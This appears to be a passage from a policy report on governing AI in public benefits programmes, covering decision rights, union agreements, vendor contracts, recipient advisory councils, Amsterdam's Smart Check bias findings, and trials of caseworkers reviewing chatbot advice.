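When an agency examines its current programme, it decides what has gone wrong and what would count as an improvement. Suppose renewals are running late and the director blames slow data entry. Quality-control staff, who recheck samples of finished cases, know which errors keep recurring. Caseworkers may know that the renewal letter asks for "proof of income" without naming the months, so people send the wrong pay slips. Recipients know how long they waited on the phone to ask about it. If the agency listens only to the director, it will probably buy software to read documents faster, and people will still send the wrong pay slips.

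During problem analysis, the agency decides whether to use AI and for what purpose. Policy staff know which rules leave room for judgement, and technical staff know what the old databases contain and how far to trust them. An independent technical expert can point out when a clearer letter or a short script would solve the problem, which a vendor has little reason to mention. Lawyers also need to take part at this stage, because an agency that signs a contract before learning that its SNAP tool needs federal approval may be paying for software it cannot use.

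Pennsylvania's Department of Human Services uses AI for a task it seems well suited to, which is scanning documents that clients upload and telling them if an image is blurred or irrelevant. According to the state's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, the software has checked nearly 400,000 documents since October 2025 and flagged about 30% of them. The state does not report what share of the flags were correct, but clients can look at a photo and see whether it is blurred. Caseworkers also spend less time deciphering bad scans.

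### From procurement to approval

In procurement, the agency chooses a vendor and sets the vendor's obligations. Leaders usually control this decision, with support from lawyers and technical staff. Caseworkers are easy to leave out, but they can suggest difficult cases that a sales demonstration avoids, such as a household with three part-time jobs and a lodger. Vendors know their software, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that they may not know benefits policy. If the agency forgets to ask for something at this stage, it will have to request it later as a favour or an extra. Yoo and colleagues explain that a vendor plans its work around demand from all its customers, so it may never schedule a change that only one agency wants.

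People building a system make policy decisions that look technical. On a typical product team, as Yoo and colleagues describe it, data scientists choose what a model tries to predict and the score at which the system acts. Designers choose the order of the screens and the default options, which a hurried caseworker is especially unlikely to change. Engineers estimate what each feature would cost, and features they judge expensive often drop out of the plan without a formal decision.

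An agency's policy staff should approve every threshold and every translation of a rule into code. Caseworkers should try the screens while the designers can still change them, and quality-control staff should set the pass marks before they see any results. Delay is costly because a mistaken requirement becomes much more expensive to correct as development goes on.

NHS England requires both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organization deploying it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documentation. A benefits agency could similarly ask for a named, accountable person at the vendor and another at the agency, both with experience deciding cases.

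Just before approval, the product is finished and the agency only has to decide whether to launch it. By then the agency has spent most of the money, and someone has probably announced a launch date. In *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says she knows of no politician who would enjoy announcing that an AI pilot had been a mistake. At least one person with a veto should therefore have no stake in the launch date.

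This is also when the public often first hears about a system. Agencies must sometimes publish a proposed rule and take comments, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that agencies do this only after finalizing their plans, when comments are unlikely to change much. For example, a recipient who could have explained the problem with the renewal letter a year earlier is instead commenting on a finished system for reading replies to it.

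### Once the system is running

While the system is in use, the agency decides repeatedly whether to keep, change or retire it. Nobody sees all the evidence for these decisions. Caseworkers see odd results in single files, quality-control staff see patterns in their samples, and technical staff see error logs. Legal aid lawyers may notice that six clients in a month have the same complaint. If the software matches people across databases, a recipient can often tell at once that a record belongs to someone else, which no employee could know from the screen.

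Vendors also keep revising their products, so the caseworker may be using a different version from the one the agency tested. After a significant update, the system should go through testing and approval again. Someone should also be responsible for retiring the system. Yoo and colleagues mention that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool used in suicide prevention without documenting what the department had learned, so the next team will have to learn it again.

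### Who decides what

The table shows one workable division of authority. It gives most people a voice throughout but limits the number who can stop a project.

| Who | Current programme | Problem analysis | Procurement | Building and testing | Before approval | Use and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency leaders | Decide what to fix | Decide whether to use AI | Decide on vendor | Informed | Decide whether to launch | Decide whether to continue |
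| Policy staff | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Decide rules and thresholds | Consulted | Decide rule changes |
| Technical staff | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Decide technical set-up | Consulted | Consulted |
| Frontline caseworkers | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted; reviewers decide cases |
| Quality-control staff | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Decide pass marks | Veto if tests fail | Consulted |
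| Lawyers | Consulted | Veto if unlawful | Veto on contract terms | Consulted | Veto if unlawful | Veto on unlawful changes |
| Vendor | No role | No role | Informed | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Independent experts | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Recipients and advocates | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |

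A drawback of vetoes is that the person who blocks a tool usually does not have to clear the backlog it was meant to reduce. Limiting each veto to a stated ground, such as a failed test, keeps it from becoming a general power to block tools. Recipients and advocates should at least be consulted, and they may well need formal powers for consultation to have any effect.

The vendor's row will be the hardest to enforce. The vendor is only supposed to advise, but its engineers work on the code every day and will choose a threshold themselves if the policy staff are too busy to do it.

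### Frontline staff and their unions

Caseworkers tend to notice faults first because they handle the original documents and answer the phone when a payment stops, and they also fix them. But they have little authority over an agency's wider practices, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban observe. Their knowledge is also easily lost in the usual channels. If forty caseworkers each correct the same misread figure in one week, the manager who deals with the vendor may not hear about any of the corrections.

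New York may have had a large-scale case of this. DC 37 is a New York City union whose members include the people who determine eligibility for SNAP and Medicaid. Rodriguez (2026), in *Making AI Work for Labor*, quotes its executive director as saying that Maximus, a state contractor, "incorrectly processed over 30,000 cases using their AI program" and that members worked overtime to fix them. The union made this allegation in its own magazine, without saying what went wrong or how many cases the program handled in total. It also has an interest in keeping the work. Still, eligibility staff would be the people to ask if an agency wanted to check the claim.

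An agency can give caseworkers more influence without giving them a veto. It could let them report suspected faults directly to quality-control staff, who can veto a system before launch, and require those staff to answer in writing. Three reports of the same fault might trigger a check of similar cases. This adds little burden, provided that managers do not treat the reports as complaints about workload.

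Unions have tried to get staff involved earlier, and the agreement closest to benefits work is in Pennsylvania. SEIU Local 668 represents about 10,000 state employees, many of them in social services and benefits. It approached the state after the governor announced a pilot of ChatGPT in 2024. In March 2025 the governor published a letter of commitments, and his administration signed a binding side letter with the union, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*. The agreement has no end date. Under it, human workers "oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

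Pennsylvania also has a joint group of union members and managers, and accounts of the group's power differ. Miller and Conti-Cook, who advised the union, call it a worker board that will oversee the introduction of the tools (*Bargaining Victory*, 2025). The state says the group meets regularly to give employees "a greater voice", which sounds like consultation. This has apparently had some effect, since the state says it used caseworkers' input in changes to COMPASS, its online benefits system, that were meant to speed up applications and reduce SNAP errors. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has 'real promise'* (2025) reports that the governor also promised to include union-covered employees in future pilots.

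However, the agreement's review clause covers generative AI, so it may not apply to a conventional risk score or the fixed-rule software that closes cases. Sharma also asks whether reviewers have enough training to spot subtle errors. Steve Catanese, the union's president, believes no other state has negotiated protections like these, and he does not think they are guaranteed to last.

*Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees* (Chapman-See, 2025) requires Washington State agencies to give unions six months' notice of generative AI that will significantly change pay, hours or working conditions. A union can then demand to bargain over the effects, but bargaining does not delay the launch unless the agency chooses to postpone it. The directive requires human review of AI in decisions about employees, such as hiring and discipline,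 but has no equivalent requirement for decisions about the public.

Many union clauses also focus on protecting workers. The New York State union CSEA (2026) put its new AI language in the employment security article of a tentative contract. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that about 38% of surveyed American union members had a contract provision on automated management or surveillance, most commonly a right to notice. These clauses may protect a caseworker's job without addressing a faulty denial of benefits.

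Unions are asking for more than they have won. *Intro to Bargaining Over AI* (Jenny Ho, 2025) lists what the public employees' union AFSCME seeks, including consultation throughout procurement and a joint technology committee. Its template request to employers covers how staff can override the system, what studies exist of the system's accuracy and what upgrades the employer expects. A recipient's lawyer would want much the same information. In Britain, the civil service union PCS seeks what would amount to a veto. It wants no AI system introduced or redesigned without early consultation and union agreement, according to Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI*.

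Even a promise to involve workers from the start can be vague. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, agreed with its unions in 2025 to give workers a voice in every phase of AI adoption, but MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) notes that the two sides understood "inception" differently. An agreement at a benefits agency should name the event that triggers workers' involvement. The agency's first written statement of the problem would be a better trigger than the request for bids.

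Giving unions a veto over every system would probably go too far. A union could block a tool because it threatens jobs, even if it gets food aid to people sooner, or accept a harmful tool because it doesn't threaten jobs. Giving the union a right to early information and a written answer to its concerns has fewer drawbacks. Union representation should never replace recipients' own representation.

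### What the contract must secure

None of these people can do much if the vendor controls the evidence. The agency should own the logs, and for each case they should record the input, the output, the software version and what the reviewer did. The contract should also entitle the agency to all test results, including failed tests and known faults. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that agencies sometimes refuse to release information about a system because it is protected intellectual property. It is best to have the vendor agree, before the contract is signed, that the agency may disclose whatever a person needs to contest a decision.

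The agency also needs the right to have rules and thresholds changed by an agreed deadline and at an agreed price. Suppose policy staff discover that the software counts student earnings it should ignore. If the vendor can wait until next spring's release to fix this, the agency will keep making a mistake it knows about. The agency should at least be able to switch off the faulty rule itself and send those cases to staff.

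The vendor needs to give the agency advance notice of updates, a written description of what has changed, and time to run its own tests. The agency should be free to refuse an update or return to the previous version. For a chatbot or document reader, these requirements should also cover any model that the vendor rents from another company, since a change to that model can alter the answers even if the vendor has changed nothing.

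Exit terms determine whether an agency could stop using the system. The agency needs its data in a format that other software can read, help during the handover, and no penalty for suspending a system that is causing harm. These terms help only if the agency can still process cases by hand.

A small county may lack the bargaining power to get all this. States and counties that use the same product could ask together, which should give them more influence over a vendor that plans around its whole customer base. If a vendor will not hand over case logs on any terms, the agency should not use its product in adverse decisions, because the agency could not explain those decisions afterwards.

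### When the vendor tests its own system

A vendor that evaluates its own system has a reason to make it look good, since the results affect whether the agency pays the vendor, renews the contract and recommends the system to others. It can do this with accurate figures. Suppose the software reads 10,000 documents and gets 200 wrong, and the vendor truthfully reports 98% accuracy. If 400 of the documents were handwritten letters from small employers, and 160 of the errors were in those letters, the software misread 40% of them. The vendor may never have measured accuracy on those letters separately, and most of the mistakes would affect people with informal jobs.

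An agency that has staked its reputation on a purchase is not neutral either. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) mention a state that said its AI system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Clearing a backlog shows that the system was fast, but its decisions could still have been wrong.

Ho and colleagues argue that federal policy makes the problem worse because it reserves benefits decisions for civil servants while requiring agencies to outsource the technology. The employees responsible for a decision may then know much less about the system than the company that built it. They also argue that adopting AI without evaluating it is likely to violate due process and conflict with procurement law. Courts may not accept this scholarly argument, but the practical case for evaluation is strong. Ho and colleagues audited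 state benefits chatbots themselves, which shows that outside testing is feasible. They also describe how the Internal Revenue Service evaluated its telephone help line as it added machine assistance, which shows that a stretched agency can evaluate its own systems.

The vendor should run tests and hand over the results, because it knows its software's weak points best. But someone else should choose the cases for the test used to decide whether to launch. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that senior staff need access to technical expertise independent of the vendor. In practice, the expert should have no financial tie to the vendor, be free to examine the logs, and report to agency leaders without going through the project manager.

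Pennsylvania consults researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania, who answer questions as needed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is a cheap way to get good advice, but it depends on officials knowing when to ask. Scheduling a review before launch and after each major update would remove that dependence. Unions need similar help. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* found that labour leaders relied on allied unions, federations or academics for technical support.

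## Giving recipients and their advocates real influence

The division of authority in the last section gives recipients and advocates a consultative role at every stage. An agency can consult them without changing anything, so their influence depends largely on how it does so and what happens when they object.

Recipients have a claim to take part because they live with the decisions. If a new system fails, a recipient may have no money for food, which is far more serious than anything the agency's director is likely to face. Recipients also know things the agency doesn't. A recipient can see that a matched record belongs to someone else, or explain that she ignored a letter because it looked just like the last four, which needed no reply.

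The usual channels for sharing this knowledge come too late to shape a system. Public comment typically opens after the agency has settled its plans, and an appeal addresses only one household's case, after the decision. In the earlier food-aid example, 300 households a month wrongly lose benefits even after review. If 20 of them appeal and win, the agency corrects those cases, but the software makes the same mistakes the next month.

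### Ways of taking part

An agency might plan to let people renew their benefits by photographing pay slips for software to read. It could learn from a survey that a third of people gave up halfway, but probably not why, and people without a smartphone might never see the survey. Watching ten people try the form would show where they get stuck. In an interview, a cleaner might explain that her employer pays in cash and that she has no pay slips.

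These methods are cheap and often enough for a low-risk tool. But they leave every choice with the agency, and they usually begin only after a product exists. Members of a standing advisory council can ask whether the agency needs the pay slips at all, and can raise the matter again six months later if nothing has changed, but the agency can still ignore their advice. To make a reluctant agency change its plans, a body needs formal powers, such as a right to obtain test results or to block a use of AI.

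### What SNAP recipients told researchers

APHSA, the agencies' association, published research in August 2025 on what SNAP recipients think of AI. Its staff spoke to 13 current or recent recipients from six states in three paid online focus groups. The facilitators first introduced AI briefly, using everyday examples such as translation and virtual assistants. They did not share their own opinions or describe how human services agencies already use AI, but they did tell participants that SNAP policy does not allow AI to make decisions.

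Participants' opinions ranged from strong enthusiasm for AI to opposition to any use of it. They generally thought a chatbot could help with very simple cases but did not trust one with complicated cases. Many worried that agencies would cut staff and that recipients would find it harder to reach a person who knew the rules. In one group, however, participants suggested that a chatbot might treat them with more dignity than an agency employee does, a view that an agency would have missed if it assumed recipients always prefer a human.

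Participants also complained that they already cannot see how agencies decide their eligibility or calculate their benefits, and they feared that AI would make this worse. They wanted to know where the agency was using AI and why, what would happen to their data, and how they could give feedback. Whatever they thought of AI, they wanted an alternative to any system that deals with the public, and a clear way to opt out. Martin and colleagues object to opt-outs because a second manual process can slow everyone down. This objection is weaker for a chatbot than for a document scanner, because the agency needs staff to answer questions anyway.

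Thirteen people cannot represent everyone who receives SNAP, and APHSA acknowledges that its participants came disproportionately from cities and from states that run SNAP directly. Participants had also just heard that AI makes no SNAP decisions, but nothing about how agencies do use it, so they were unlikely to say much about the risk scores that at least 16 states use to select cases for extra review. An agency that repeats the exercise should describe to participants the system it is considering.

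### Medicaid's advisory councils

Since July 2025, every state has had to run a Beneficiary Advisory Council of current and former Medicaid recipients, their relatives and their carers, which could discuss AI. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued the rule in April 2024, according to its *Medicaid Advisory Committees & Beneficiary Advisory Councils*. States had long had advisory committees, but a CMS toolkit says the old rules did not prioritize recipients' views. The council meets at least quarterly, separately from a broader Medicaid Advisory Committee that also includes doctors and health plans. Council members must hold 20% of the seats on that committee until July 2027, and 25% from then on.

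The councils' remit is wide enough to cover AI. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Single State agency*), a council and the state together choose topics from a list that includes eligibility, enrolment and renewal processes, communications with recipients, and biases in the programme. At least one of the agency's executives must attend. The state must publish minutes that include any actions taken or expected in response to feedback, and an annual report in which it responds to the council's recommendations.

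The councils can only advise, however, and cannot delay or veto anything. The state must give members the research "or other information needed" to take part. A council could cite this requirement when asking for a chatbot's test results, but it is weaker than a right to specific documents. The head of the Medicaid agency also chooses the members. They cannot serve consecutive terms, which brings in new people but also means members leave at about the time they have learned how the agency works.

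No council is known to have discussed AI, although 22 states use it in Medicaid. Some discussions may have gone unnoticed, since the councils are new and can meet in private. Alabama Medicaid Agency's *Beneficiary Advisory Council (BAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) describes a 47-minute meeting in April that came close to the subject. Nine of the twelve members attended, along with 15 other people, including the agency's chief information officer. When asked about websites and apps, members said the online directory of doctors was out of date. They also complained that the agency bounced people between phone numbers. Both complaints would matter to anyone planning a chatbot, but the minutes don't mention one.

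Councils elsewhere have worked on things that AI may soon affect. Mississippi's council members reviewed the letters that tell people whether they are eligible, according to the Mississippi Division of Medicaid's *Beneficiary Advisory Council Meeting Minutes* (2025). Rhode Island's council has given feedback on communications materials, and its June 2026 agenda included the new federal work requirements, according to the Rhode Island EOHHS's *Medicaid Beneficiary Advisory Council (BAC) Quarter 4 Meeting Agenda* (2026). West Virginia's council also had work requirements on a 2026 agenda, but the West Virginia Beneficiary Advisory Council's *Meeting Minutes* shows that only one of its four members was present.

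A state could make better use of these councils by giving them a yearly list of every AI system in its Medicaid programme and telling them about each proposed system before looking for a vendor. Neither step needs a change in federal law.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted a recipients' council on a system to detect incorrect welfare applications, and went ahead after the council told it to stop. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and figures on its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the data.

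Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people would avoid debt collection.

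The designers took more care than most. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also avoided postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to investigators.

The training data was a weakness. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in the investigators' conclusions. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

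The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

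The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said he doubted the whole council would ever have supported it.

To test for bias, the city next ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the result depends on what one measures.

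| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken, but by the other three it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, improving one of these measures generally makes another worse. Amsterdam chose to equalize the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is a judgement about who should bear which harm, and recipients are at least as qualified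 to make it as data scientists are.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

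The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in a different direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

In a pilot that ran in spring and summer 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, with real consequences for the people it flagged. Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but a low threshold does not readily explain the reversal.

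The project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, although the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the aggregate figures and its code, so its account deserves more weight. But those figures came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers independently screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center account says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening, which would have prevented a fair comparison between the model and the caseworkers.

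In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had reviewed the system for the city, had recently advised him to stop. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It returned to screening by caseworkers, although it had found that they were biased too. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

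If the council had held a veto, the city would not have tried a flawed model on real applicants, and it could have spent some of the money on staff. But the city would probably not have learned about its caseworkers' bias, which it measured while developing the model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, responded that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

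### What advocates could find out about Avola

The Participation Council at least got a detailed presentation. Advocates elsewhere often have to start with whatever the agency publishes. Dutch authorities list their algorithms in public registers, partly so that citizens and their advocates can hold them to account. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examined how much one such register helps by studying its entry for Avola, software that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use when deciding who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote from the benefits legislation, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

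The study had eight participants: four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about the city, and two from civil society organizations. After interviews and a session on the register, six attended three-hour workshops, one for city employees and one for the other participants. Each received a large printed map of Avola and the people and procedures around it, based mainly on the register entry. They added what was missing and wrote questions about what they did not understand. The researchers combined the six maps and used a method from safety engineering to trace how an error could get past each safeguard.

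The outsiders noticed many gaps. The register listed the city's assessments of the effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not include what they had found or who had done them. A civil society participant pointed out that it emphasized the caseworker's final say but left out caseworkers' working conditions, such as whether they were short of time or had to justify every departure from Avola's recommendation. An ombudsman employee said that personal data might be out of date, in which case a caseworker who trusts Avola because it "implements the law" could deny welfare to an eligible person.

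The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment only because city employees cooperated. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the city was not tracking error rates. The form included a question about how the city measured errors, and the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If the city handles complaints one at a time and does not count errors, it cannot discover that 50 people have complained about the same faulty rule.

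This was a small study of one system, and it describes possible failures that the researchers worked out, not harms they observed. No recipients took part. The researchers chose advocates and ombudsmen partly because they can make better use of technical information. That makes some sense, but the ombudsman staff added the least to the maps and found the exercise remote from their own work, which starts with the person affected. An agency should give advocates the full assessments and test results, and should also ask recipients what happens to them, because neither group can easily supply what the other knows.

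### Payment, access and time

Recipients often have less spare time and money than any other participant. Most officials attend as part of their paid work, while a recipient may lose a shift to be there. Oregon's law overlooks this difference, requiring two Medicaid recipients on the state's advisory committee but paying members only their travel costs, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *State Law and Federal Regulations*.

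Paying recipients can also reduce their benefits. SNAP counts all income that isn't specifically excluded, and the exclusion for irregular income covers only $30 a quarter. If the agency counts a $200 fee, a household could lose roughly $50 to $90 in food aid, depending on its housing costs and how the agency classifies the fee. For most people under 65, Medicaid eligibility depends on taxable income, which would normally include a fee. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and older people with little money, doesn't count the first $65 of monthly earnings or half of the rest. Reimbursing actual expenses is usually safer, and SNAP doesn't count reimbursements for volunteers' out-of-pocket costs.

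The federal rule on Medicaid councils requires states to give members financial support "if necessary", but it does not exempt that support from any of these income tests. An agency should therefore keep expenses separate from fees and tell each person in writing, before they accept, how a fee would affect their benefits. It should also let them take a smaller fee or none. Someone from the eligibility team should calculate the effect, since a mistake could leave a member with a debt to the agency they are advising.

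The same rule requires telephone access to every meeting, a rotating mix of in-person and online meetings, reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and help for people with limited English. It does not mention childcare, but an agency can pay for it as part of financial support. The federal government covers half the cost of these councils.

Members also need technical help from someone who doesn't work for the project team. The Smart Check team struggled to explain its variables in plain terms, and an adviser working for the council could have explained some of them and asked harder questions. Members also need enough time, which is at least as important. Participants in the Avola study had preparatory sessions and then a three-hour workshop on a single system. Rhode Island's council had 45 minutes in June for all of its new business, including work requirements, rules for non-citizens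 and the wider advisory committee's annual report. If an agency adds an AI system to an agenda that full, members will mostly ask undemanding questions about it.

### Can participation legitimize a decision already made?

Critics worry that participation mainly helps agencies justify decisions they have already made. An agency can hold some meetings and then say it consulted the people affected. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The project summary on openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, although the council advised the city to abandon the project. The city had already gone against that advice when it entered its pilot in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

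Still, the criticism is too sweeping. The council got age removed from the model, and it warned in its letter of the risk of discrimination 20 months before the alderman stopped the pilot for much the same reason. But he made that decision after the pilot's results came in, and there is no way to tell whether he would have made it without the letter. The council influenced the design but probably had little effect on whether the project went ahead.

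To show that participation changed something, an agency should record before the first meeting what it plans to do and which choices are still open. If it will not consider dropping the project, it should tell participants, because some may then decline to take part. Afterwards, it should record each recommendation, along with the agency's response and reasons. Colorado's Medicaid programme has been developing a spreadsheet to track its council's recommendations and the department's responses, according to Health First Colorado (2026). Participants should be able to add their own account to the record, since they may remember the discussion differently.

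A better test of recipients' and advocates' influence is how the agency handled the objection it least wanted to hear, and whether anything then improved for recipients, such as fewer eligible people losing coverage at renewal. Counting accepted recommendations would be misleading, because an agency could adopt 19 suggestions about wording and reject the one about automatic terminations.

Better records will not help if the agency can ignore what recipients and their advocates say. For any system that can lead to adverse decisions, a recipients' council should have a right to see the test results, error rates and impact assessments, and to receive a written reply to its comments before the agency signs a contract. A full veto is harder to justify, because a council of 15 cannot speak for the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam, and APHSA's focus groups showed how much recipients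 disagree. Someone who has waited two months for food aid may well want software that the council would block.

A reasonable compromise is to send the council's objection to elected officials, who must vote on it in public before the agency can proceed. In Amsterdam, members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. A year earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to stop. With an automatic referral, elected members could have debated that objection before the city tested the model on anyone.

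Without such a power, advocates may have to go to court. Dutch activists did so over SyRI, a national system that combined personal data from government databases to look for welfare fraud (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). The government had introduced it despite objections from its own data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation. The activists won in 2020, after the system had been in use for about six years.

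## Testing the AI and its human reviewers together

A recipients' council that asks for test results may hear only that the software is 95% accurate. That figure usually describes the software working alone. In most benefits work, an employee sees the output and decides what to do with it, so the council should ask how often the employee and the software together get a case right.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two tools and tries both on the same 1,000 cases. Tool A makes 50 mistakes and tool B makes 100. A's mistakes look plausible, and reviewers catch only 5 of them. B makes more obvious mistakes, such as recording an income of zero when the file contains a pay slip, and reviewers catch 70. That leaves 45 wrong decisions with A and 30 with B, so the less accurate tool gives better results. But if reviewers distrust B and wrongly override 18 of its 900 correct outputs, B's total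 rises to 48, and A gives slightly better results.

The agency could not have learned this from the vendors' accuracy figures. It also needs to know the detection rate, which automation bias lowers, and how often reviewers reject correct outputs. Researchers call the tendency to reject sound advice because it comes from a machine "algorithm aversion". To measure automation bias or algorithm aversion, an agency has to watch people use the tool on cases for which the agency already knows the correct answer.

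### Ben Green's argument against untested oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking whether people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents on such oversight and found that they rarely cite evidence that it works. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only case review.

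His first criticism is that most research suggests people do this badly, following wrong outputs and overriding right ones. Explanations of how the software reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The task is also hard partly because an agency buys software expecting it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the predictions.

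He also argues that a promise of human review makes bad tools easier to approve. Austria's public employment service called its algorithm for sorting job seekers objective and precise, but told critics that it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. When such a tool fails, the employee closest to the decision tends to get the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, even though they had not chosen the system and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

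Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee the tool and that their decisions improve. He suggests first testing members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then practitioners. The agency would have to publish its case and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body approved it. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology after a public meeting. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly calls for using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

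Reviewers may do better than Green suggests. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk score's errors. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public employees about the algorithmic tools they use. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But interviews are weak evidence of how often people defer, since those who defer without noticing cannot report it.

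Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, along with equal treatment. A recipient may reasonably want a person to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but an agency that relies on it should stop telling the public that reviewers catch the software's errors.

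Green's standard could also delay useful tools while an untested existing process keeps making mistakes. That is a real drawback, but he asks for proof only above some threshold of risk, and two trials published in 2026 show that agencies and researchers can run such tests in benefits work. Even excellent results would not answer every objection, because recipients could still object to being scored for fraud even if reviewers caught every error in the scores.

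### A chatbot and 125 caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to food-aid work, reported in *LLMs in social services*. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and a dozen or more other programmes, but they do not decide cases. They had about four years' experience on average.

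Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers drafted the questions with an AI model, using federal data on the mistakes agencies commonly make, and two experts in SNAP quality control confirmed each answer. The questions were deliberately hard. For example, one asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for an older client but not for a younger adult without a disability.

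Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance instead of using a live chatbot, and chose which to show so they could set its accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong out of 45) to 100%. The results should stay useful as AI improves, because they describe how people respond to a given level of accuracy, whichever model produces it.

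| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | 27 points |

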